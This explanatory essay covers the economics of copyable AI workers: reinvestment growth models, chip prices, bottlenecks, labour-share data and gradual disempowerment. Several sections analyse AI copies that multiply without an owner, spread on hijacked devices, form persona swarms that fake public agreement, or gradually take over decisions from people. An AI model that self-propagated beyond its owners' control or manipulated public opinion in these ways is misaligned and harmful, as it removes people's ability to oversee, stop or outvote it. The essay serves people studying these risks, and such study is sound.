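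The shortage of people is also why labour is well paid. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek explains that land was once the scarce input and labour wasn't worth much. Industrial machinery then made labour scarce, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold.

An AI copy is a machine that does a person's work, so it doesn't need a person to use it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start with the simplest case, in which machines can replace people completely:

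Y = AK + BL

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines (including the chips that run AI copies), and L is the number of people. Each machine produces A a year, and each person produces B. Since output can become new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose A is 0.3, people reinvest half of all output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year, without any new inventions. If inventors also keep raising A, growth keeps accelerating. People still produce as much as before, but their share of output, BL/(AK + BL), shrinks towards zero.

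### The growth rate of a reinvesting population

The same loop can operate inside one company. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a year and costs o dollars a year to run, mostly for electricity and maintenance. Adding another copy costs c dollars, mostly for chips. N copies then produce a yearly surplus of (r − o)N dollars, which buys (r − o)N/c new copies:

dN/dt = ((r − o)/c)N

The population grows at the rate (r − o)/c, which replaces b in the earlier growth equation. If a new copy costs $50,000 (c), earns $35,000 a year (r) and costs $10,000 a year to run (o), its yearly surplus of $25,000 pays for half of another copy. The population then grows at 50 percent a year and, if the owner reinvests continuously, doubles in 0.693/0.5, or about 1.4 years. At that rate, a thousand copies would become about 148,000 in ten years.

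That assumes earnings stay the same. If other companies can run equally good copies, they will charge a little less to win customers, and r will fall. The table shows what happens to growth if costs don't change.

| Earnings per copy | Surplus per copy | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $25,000 | 50% | 1.4 years |
| $25,000 | $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $15,000 | $5,000 | 10% | 6.9 years |
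| $10,000 | $0 | 0% | never |

In practice, growth would stop before the last row because chips wear out. If they last five years, the owner needs $10,000 a year per copy to replace them, so the population stops growing once earnings fall to $20,000. If investors also insist on a return of 10 percent a year, or $5,000 per copy, they stop adding copies once earnings fall to $25,000, where r just covers the full cost of a copy, including that return.

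Falling earnings don't always slow growth, because the growth rate depends on the surplus divided by c. If copies also help to design and build chips, c may fall as well. If r, o and c all halve, the population still grows at 50 percent a year. An economy of copyable workers could therefore grow very fast even if each copy earns very little.

### Robin Hanson's copyable minds

In *The Age of Em*, George Mason University economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in detail an economy of copyable workers. The workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. A company could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

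As long as a job pays more than an em's hardware costs, someone can profit by making another em to do it. Hanson estimates that once ems scanned from about a thousand people compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. He calls these wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls Malthus's theory a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

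Hanson estimates that the world economy would double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make labour as fast as they make other capital. He bases the figure partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on how much faster growth became with each earlier era. The historical pattern is weak evidence because there have been only three eras (foraging, farming and industry). The factory estimate covers machinery, but a real economy would also have to expand its mines, power stations and transport at the same speed.

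Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, since language models already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages assumes only that workers are cheap to copy and good enough to replace one another, and that owners compete, so it doesn't depend on emulation.

Hanson predicts that wages will take a larger share of the world's income, while in Trammell and Korinek's model that share falls to zero. Much of this disagreement comes from how they classify earnings. Hanson counts what an em earns as wages, even if it goes straight to the hardware's owner as rent. Trammell and Korinek count a machine's earnings as income from capital. In both accounts, human workers receive a shrinking share of income.

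That doesn't have to make people poor. In another post on Econlib, Caplan reports that he and Hanson largely agree that humans could keep consuming well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines earned only enough to cover their upkeep. But people could no longer count on their wages to live this well, so they would need to own property or receive a share of what others own.

### Why better AI could make chips more expensive

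The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects almost the opposite in the short run. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), he imagines an AI software engineer that matches a human and runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If a company would pay a person more than $250,000 a year for the same work, it should be willing to pay about that much to rent the chip. That is 15 times the market rent when he wrote, which was about $1.90 an hour.

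If chip-makers could quickly produce as many chips as anyone wanted, they would compete the rent back down. Patel thinks they can't. By his estimate, the supply of AI computing power roughly triples each year, because three things multiply together:

- better chip technology, a factor of 1.4;
- new factories, a factor of 1.2;
- production capacity that AI takes over from other devices, a factor of 1.8.

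The last factor will shrink soon because AI will already be using 86 percent of the most important production lines by the end of 2027. The second factor is hard to raise before 2030 because the machines that print the finest chips are in short supply.

Some prices have already moved in the direction he expects. Short-term rents for AI chips rose more than 40 percent from their low point in February 2026. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, which Patel puts at roughly twice the short-term rent. These increases show demand is growing faster than supply, but they are still far below a factor of 15.

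His figure also assumes that the millionth artificial engineer is worth as much as the first. Patel defends this by comparing copies to skilled immigrants, who generally don't lower wages in the long run because they specialise, innovate and create demand for other people's work. He admits that a sudden enough increase might have a different effect. One reader suggested that an artificial engineer's value could fall to $50,000 once such engineers were common, which would still support a rent three times the one Patel started from.

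Better software gets more work out of each chip, which is how chip rents could rise in 2026 while the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that access to the most capable models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones. Patel thinks that trivial uses, such as generating short videos, would no longer be worth their cost.

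Patel and Hanson both expect a copy's earnings to end up close to the cost of its hardware, Hanson because plentiful copies would bring the earnings down and Patel because scarce chips would push the cost up. In the earlier example, investors who need $5,000 in profit and $10,000 for wear on every $50,000 they spend would pay up to about $83,000 for the hardware of a copy with a $25,000 surplus. Hardware sellers would then collect most of the gain, and chip production would limit how fast the number of copies grew.

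Patel agrees that this would be temporary. Once robots can turn sand and copper into computers, he expects the price of computing power to fall towards the cost of raw materials and tools, which would bring his account close to Hanson's.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate of about 3 percent. The estimates he uses show that the growth rate has risen tenfold before. It first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

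He attributes much of this acceleration to a loop in which more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If AI systems could replace human workers, output could again pay for more workers, and the loop would restart.

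The records for early centuries are poor, and many economists see one big jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth acceleration. But the argument also draws on ordinary models of modern growth, which Davidson finds predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour well enough.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion even after allowing for land and other natural resources, which nobody can produce. In their model, output grows at a/(1 − k), where a is the growth rate of technology and k is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can produce. If k is a third, as it roughly is today, technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines can replace people, natural resources are the only input the economy can't produce. They now account for less than 5 percent of income, so k rises to about 0.95 and growth to 20 percent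 a year.

Copies might also speed up growth by doing research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. But new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and standard estimates suggest that automating research alone would not be enough for explosive growth. Software may be an exception, because returns to software research seem to have diminished more slowly.

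In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He multiplied the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, which he put at over 30 percent, by the chance that it then leads to explosive growth, which he put at over a third. The first number now looks too low, given AI's progress since then. If such AI were certain to arrive in time, the chance of explosive growth would be his second number, over a third.

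### Work that copies can't do

The main objection is that an economy needs many kinds of work, and the kinds that AI can't do will limit how much the economy can produce. Suppose 100 people make a product that requires each kind of work in fixed proportion, and 20 of them do work that AI copies can't do. Copies take over the other 80 jobs, and the people who held them retrain for the remaining work. Now 100 people do the work that 20 did before, so output can rise fivefold. Adding more copies can't raise it further.

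Even that increase depends on the 80 people being able to retrain. If none of them can, the original 20 still limit output, and the company can only make the same amount more cheaply.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a well-known model of this kind, which Trammell and Korinek describe. It also covers economies that can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by using more of another. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling in the example rises from 5 times the original output to 25 times. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which economists know only roughly.

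The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more. With fixed proportions, it doubles each time the share of work that only people can do halves. Steady progress in automation could therefore keep an economy growing quickly for a long time, even if some work is never automated. If the ceiling stayed at five times current output, the economy could still grow by about 8 percent a year for 20 years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise a different bottleneck. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If discovering a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would shorten the process only from twelve years to eight.

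Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet, ordinary technologies that changed a great deal. The newer essay treats the bottlenecks as changeable and discusses how regulators could make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. If reforms like that succeed, the bottleneck case becomes weaker.

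Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth, perhaps because people want a human to do them, as with some kinds of care. But he argues that companies would have enormous incentives to remove these bottlenecks, and that explosive growth would require only one country to do so. He also points out that China's economy grew by over 9 percent a year for four decades, so 30 percent would be only about three times as fast. However, China was largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson puts the chance that a bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth below 50 percent, but admits he has spent very little time on the question.

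New kinds of work could also keep people necessary. Web development, for example, did not exist a century ago. Trammell and Korinek think new tasks may delay full automation for a long time, but not forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and a machine that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Charles Jones (of the bottleneck model) and colleagues bring the two sides closer together. They assume an elasticity of 0.5 and work out three scenarios for the United States, without saying how likely each one is. By 2030, AI has raised output by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy is by then growing at 15 percent a year, and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

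Faster research adds little in any of these scenarios, because it still depends on physical work and takes decades to have its full effect. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so it can't produce the most explosive outcomes. Even with bottlenecks included, it shows that very fast growth is possible for a few years.

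### Early economic evidence

Output per hour of human work is a good test of whether copies are replacing labour. Copies add output without adding human hours, so if they were doing a lot of extra work, output per hour should rise unusually fast.

Korinek and colleagues write that AI has had fairly small effects on the labour market so far, even though people's use of it has grown rapidly. They think the economic effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much more extreme change.

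Part of the growth in total output comes from building AI systems rather than from what they produce. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that AI infrastructure accounted for most US growth in late 2025. His estimate is probably too high if it includes imported chips, because national accounts subtract imports. The first half of the loop, in which output is spent on making more AI copies, is clearly happening, but there is much less evidence for the second half, in which those copies produce more output.

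Dwarkesh Patel estimates that computing power triples each year, much faster than the 50 percent annual growth in the worked example. This is partly because investors and older businesses pay for chips that the copies' earnings can't yet cover.

This evidence looks more like the bottleneck case, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth, because AI is still a small part of the economy. Suppose copies produced 0.5 percent of US output in 2026, and their output tripled each year along with computing power. Measured against total US output in 2026, the increase would be 1 percent in 2027, 3 percent in 2028 and 9 percent in 2029. Growth would look almost normal until shortly before it surged. If bottlenecks reduced the value of each extra copy, the early years would look much the same, but the large later increases would not happen.

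Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027. Data on output per hour in 2028 and 2029 should therefore be much better evidence of which scenario is occurring than anything published so far.

### Who gains when people own the copies

A company doesn't pay its copies, so their earnings go to people. Which people gain depends on what is scarce. In the worked example, if only one company has good copies, it can keep charging $35,000 for each copy's work. If rivals have equally good copies, the price falls towards cost and customers gain. If chips are scarce, chip-makers can charge more and take the gain.

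The leading developers currently seem to keep much of the gains from AI. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Anthropic's profit margin rose from 40 percent in 2025 to probably over 80 percent in 2026 for running its Fable models. The largest companies have an advantage because they can spread the one-off cost of training over more users. Competition from open-weight models counters this advantage, but it would reduce the developers' profits and not the chip-makers'.

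*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that once AI can replace human thinking, physical capital such as chips and robots will become the new scarce input. The share of income that goes to AI may soar at first, then fall as more income goes to the owners of physical capital.

Human wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as existing workers, average wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills are different, both groups gain from specialising and the total wages of existing workers rise, though some of those workers earn less.

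The comparison fails if the supply of equipment or land can't grow as fast as the workforce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that factories and other traditional capital may be harder to expand than AI hardware. If so, each new worker, human or artificial, would have less to work with and add less to output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also expects wages to fall as machines accumulate, but points out that total output would also grow, so there would be more to share.

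Wages also depend on how closely a copy can substitute for a person. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, better machines still raise wages unless they are extremely close substitutes for people. With a land share of 5 percent, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. That seems very high for work where customers care whether a person does it, such as childcare or sport, but not for writing routine code.

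In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, how workers and owners divide the gains depends on how fast the economy can add capital. In the substantial scenario, wages in 2030 would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI if capital could expand freely, but only 1.9 percent higher with the slower expansion they consider realistic. In the extreme scenario, wages in office, professional and other cognitive jobs would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in all other jobs would be 34 percent higher.

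### When a copy's earnings go to no owner

An owner normally spends some of the profit and pays tax on it. If this leaves 40 percent for new copies, the population in the worked example grows at 20 percent a year instead of 50. A population with no owner could reinvest everything. If the two started at the same size and faced the same prices, the ownerless one would be about 20 times as large after ten years.

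Ownerless copies would still benefit customers, who would get the work they paid for, and sellers of chips and electricity, who would have more business. But nobody would receive the profits or be able to decide when to stop making copies. The copies would also bid against people for chips and power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an extreme case in which AI captures a growing share of the economy and all the benefits of faster growth. It seems unlikely that AI would capture all the benefits while people still own land and power stations that the copies need, but this becomes more plausible if the copies can buy those too.

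Legal ownership may not be enough to prevent this. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms own machines, and the software in each machine divides its output between new machines and goods for people. New machines inherit the software of the machines that made them. If an error makes some software devote slightly more output to new machines, the machines running it multiply a little faster than the others.

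If buyers could see exactly what each machine's software did, they would pay less for the faulty ones, which would gradually disappear. But if buyers can judge a machine only by imperfect signs of its performance, small faults are hard to detect. As a fault gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage. For example, if the advantage is proportional to the fault and the penalty to its square, a fault of 1 percent brings an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of only 0.0001. Small faults can therefore spread and accumulate. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and people to consume nothing.

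The proof doesn't show how long this would take, and it includes no way to correct the fault except through prices. Real owners could inspect their machines, reinstall the original software or switch them off. These remedies would work only if the owners noticed the problem while they still controlled enough of the machines.

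## How this concern differs from concern about lost jobs

Concern about self-propagating AI is about how many AI actors are running, who decides that number and whether anyone can lower it, whereas concern about lost jobs is about which tasks machines take over from people. The two are easy to confuse because a company that replaces its staff with AI may also be one whose AI copies are multiplying.

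| | Displacement | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A machine does a task well and cheaply enough for an employer to choose it | A system's own activity, or its owner's reinvestment, leads to more copies |
| Measure | Employment, wages, workers' share of income | Running copies, doubling time, removal rate, number of separate hosts |
| Reversibility | Employers can rehire, but skills and careers may be gone | Easy while one owner controls the copies, very hard once nobody does |
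| Who suffers harm | Workers in exposed jobs and the places that depend on them | Anyone who shares the networks, resources or institutions that the copies use |
| Remedy | Retraining, wage insurance, taxes and transfers | Limits on copying, better security, ways to find and stop copies |

Reversibility is less clear-cut than the table suggests. An employer who regrets automating a job can hire people again, but this gets harder once those who knew the work have left and nobody has trained to replace them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which essential infrastructure depends so heavily on AI that switching it off would be as harmful as switching off the power grid. The owners would know where every copy is but couldn't stop them without causing that harm. Almost everyone would want to stop copies running on hijacked devices, but it is difficult to find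 them all.

### One without the other

Suppose a bank employs 500 people in a call centre. It buys an AI system that can handle up to 400 calls at once and lays off 450 of them. The number of copies never exceeds what the bank has paid for, and it falls to zero if the bank ends the contract. Someone worried only about propagation would find nothing wrong, even though 450 people lost their jobs.

By contrast, if copies of an AI ran on hijacked television boxes and spent all their time looking for more boxes, they would take nobody's job. They might create some work for security staff. But they would harm the people whose electricity and internet connections they used, and anyone the network attacked.

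In a market of copyable workers, AI systems can multiply and people can lose jobs at the same time, because each copy's earnings help pay for the next and every new copy competes with people who do the same work. But either can also happen without the other. If customers want far more of the work once it is cheap, the number of copies could rise a hundredfold while human employment stays level. Employment could also keep falling after the copies stop multiplying, as companies reorganise around systems they already own.

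### What has happened to jobs and pay

Call centres are one of the first places to look for displacement, because chatbots also answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the number of call centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall is the steepest.

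The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though call centres might also have lost work for other reasons, such as customers doing more for themselves in apps.

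A fall of about 5 percent in two and a half years is modest, but it can be hard on the workers who leave. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who moved found jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, although entry-level openings are a problem. This doesn't contradict Revelio Labs, because the Philippine figure covers information technology and other business services as well as call centres, and one country can gain work while the world total falls.

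American evidence is mixed too. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that more than 60 percent of service companies in its regional survey used AI in 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Layoffs remained uncommon, and companies mostly responded by retraining workers. A separate analysis of job advertisements found little sign of a distinct fall in demand for workers due to AI.

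Young workers may be an exception. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. But New York Fed economists estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates, because managers find it harder to train new staff at a distance. AI may still have had some effect, but it is probably not the main cause.

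#### The fall in workers' share of income

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 when workers receive less than half. Their share peaked at about 58 percent in 1970. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that drop equals roughly $2.8 trillion a year.

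Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before language models. Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) uses a different measure and finds that the fall since the pandemic closely resembles those after earlier recessions. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

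AI could still be lowering workers' share of income without replacing anyone. Technology companies now earn about 30 percent of the profits of the S&P 500, a group of large American companies, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic, and they employ relatively few people. Google's parent company earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. If companies spend heavily on chips, profits rise faster than wages, regardless of how the chips are used. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that AI could also lower the share by doing some tasks that highly paid people used to do, so a computer science graduate may still find a job but earn less.

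None of these statistics would directly show that a population of AI systems was spreading. Employment figures count people, so a hundredfold increase in copies would not change them unless it affected somebody's work or pay.

### The case for putting work first

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the field of AI safety concentrates on misuse and rogue AI, while the greatest immediate risk may be to people's livelihoods and their control over their working lives. They cite research that found 21 percent fewer freelance job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and 17 percent fewer for creating images after image generators appeared.

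Hazra and colleagues also consider how insecurity affects people over a lifetime. People normally save during stable careers and live on the savings later. If AI makes careers unpredictable, workers have to save more as a precaution or cut back whenever their income drops, while investors, who live on capital instead of wages, are largely unaffected. The researchers want support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, and a wider range of people involved in AI policy.

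The harms from lost jobs can already be measured, which makes policies to reduce them easier to test. A government can test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a good job and take a worse one, by comparing those who received it with those who didn't. It can't run a similar trial on a large population of ownerless AI systems, because none is known to exist. Tawil adds that wage insurance and practical training are worth testing whether AI replaces workers quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

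But the fact that job losses are easier to measure doesn't mean they are the larger harm. The freelance figures count advertisements on a few kinds of online marketplace, and broader American data show much smaller effects. A government can also compensate displaced workers late, though earlier is better. An ownerless population of AI systems is far easier to stop while it is small, so waiting until its harms are measurable could mean waiting too long.

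The disagreement is partly about attention and money, and the two problems need different experts. Hazra and colleagues also treat work as a question of power as well as income. They worry that replacing human labour would weaken people's influence over society.

### If every job were saved

Even if a law fully prevented employers from cutting jobs or wages because of AI, hijacked devices would still attack websites, and AI copies would still compete with people for chips and electricity. Employees might keep their jobs and pay while AI systems made more and more of the decisions.

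*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a separate kind of catastrophe, in which people could remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. A guaranteed job would not prevent the loss or make it reversible, because it would give people an income but no say over how many AI systems there were or what they did.

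#### Institutions that count heads

Many institutions treat the number of people who support something as information. A petition with a million signatures matters because a million people presumably cared enough to sign it. If one person can produce a million signatures with little effort, institutions can learn very little from the number.

This was a problem before AI could write well. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. Investigators could find many of the fakes by their repeated wording.

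Language models remove that clue. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health programme, Medicaid. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People who tried to tell such comments from human ones did about as well as guessing. Weiss then told the government what he had done.

To pass as a member of an online community, an AI agent needs a convincing history, which it doesn't need just to post a comment. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, warns that groups of AI agents could keep up consistent characters for months, adapt to people's reactions and create a false impression of widespread agreement. People often take cues from what others seem to believe, so a swarm could influence them even without good arguments. The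 paper is a forecast based on existing research and doesn't measure the effect of real swarms on votes.

Elections themselves are better protected, because officials tie each vote to a registered person. That protection would weaken if some AI systems gained political rights. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that if digital minds can have interests that matter morally, mass-produced ones could together have an enormous claim to resources and influence. They think that ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

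For example, if the copies of one digital citizen doubled in number every three days in a country with 10 million human voters, they would have as many votes as all the humans after about 70 days. A country therefore can't give every citizen an equal vote and also allow unlimited copying. It could make all the copies of one original share a single vote, but copies can develop different views, as Spore.fun's Adam and Eve did.

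#### Proof of personhood

One way to make head counts meaningful again is proof of personhood, which lets someone show that they are a real person, and only one person, without giving their name. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes how this could work:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it.
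2. The issuer gives that person a digital credential.
3. When the person joins a website, cryptography proves that they hold a credential and creates a pseudonym that works only on that site.

The person can't use the same credential to open a second account on the site, so someone who runs a million AI copies still gets only one account there. Two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same user.

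People can still lend or sell their credentials. If 10,000 people each accept $20, someone can buy 10,000 supporters for $200,000. That is much more than fake accounts cost now, but a company or a government could afford it. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a message, because its owner can let an AI write everything. People who can't get a credential, or don't trust the issuer, would not be heard, and the issuer would gain power over who counts as a person online.

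The idea suits petitions and polls, where the number of responses matters most. It is less useful for public comments, because American agencies are supposed to weigh their substance rather than count them as votes. AI copies could still overwhelm agency staff with thousands of different objections that each take time to answer.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Fake petitions interfere with one way in which people influence society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose nearly all of their influence, even if no AI system ever rebelled or hid what it was doing. The argument has six premises:

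1. The economy, culture and governments now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI reduces that dependence, people's influence weakens and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where the economy, culture or governments already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
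5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, for instance when a rich industry buys political influence.
6. If enough goes wrong together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not even survive.

The first premise is modest, but some of the evidence for it is outdated. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American output as remarkably stable, at around 60 percent for over a century. The New York Fed's measure shows it declining since the early 2000s. Pay was therefore already growing more slowly than output when people still did nearly all the work.

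The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Governments have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and do skilled work, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The main evidence that this dependence matters comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but says most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live fairly comfortably with little political power. Those two countries fit the disempowerment argument better than poor ones would, because they show that people can lack influence even when they are well off.

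Norway is a counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and remains a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. Rich democracies would start from a similar position if AI became their main source of revenue. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

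Copying matters most to the third premise. Companies that insist on human judgement may lose business to companies that add cheap AI copies instead. Copying could also affect culture. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers.

A small example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been slight, but the personality no longer depends on the product where it began.

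The fifth premise is why paying everyone an income might not be enough. If a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support its citizens, they depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Redistribution would solve the income problem, but it would make people's political influence more important and less secure.

#### Objections and replies

Many critics expect people to keep their power by owning assets. They argue that someone with shares and a good AI adviser could earn as much from investments as any AI system could, and that owners could tell their AI systems what to do. Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on. This reply shows that owners would be vulnerable, but not that governments would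 stop enforcing their property rights.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this kind of catastrophe about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a disaster caused by misaligned AI, which doesn't do what its developers or users want. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better and warn them of trouble in time to fix it.

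Much then depends on whom the AI serves. Defenders say that an AI loyal to a ministry or a corporation would serve the institution, while the person officially in charge might have little power. They compare that person to the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes. One critic answered that kings didn't lose power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both beheaded. The critic is right that the British monarchy's decline involved violence, which makes it a poor model of a slow and peaceful loss of control, but it still shows that an office can keep its title long after losing its power.

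Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict, organised resistance and changes of direction. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

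Recent politics partly supports his view. Hindustan Times reports that pay rising more slowly than prices contributed to the voter anger behind the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 midterm elections. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politics to limit any further fall in workers' share of income. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries and companies that hold back fall behind those that don't, and that resistance weakens as people become less necessary. If so, both sides could be right about different periods, and resistance would have to succeed while voters and workers still had leverage.

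Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be a good thing. He pointed out that the aristocracy declined during the Industrial Revolution and few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to other humans and remained citizens in a society that still needed people. The comparison is more convincing if AI systems have interests that deserve weight. If they don't, power would pass from people to systems that can't benefit from it.

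Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to delay disempowerment at best, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more reason they have to get around it.

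### Bargaining power

Concerns about lost jobs and about self-propagating AI both involve the power people have because others need their work. A strike by 5,000 workers is effective because the employer can't replace them quickly. If AI could do their jobs and enough chips were available, the employer could start 5,000 copies that afternoon. Even if it never did so and nobody lost a job, the workers would have less power in pay negotiations because both sides would know they could be replaced.

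American workers already seem to have lost some of this power for other reasons. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told the Wall Street Journal that workers' share of income is falling mainly because they "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages".

Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders to attack a crowd. A government that could add AI systems to its security forces as easily as a company adds them to a call centre would need the consent of fewer people.

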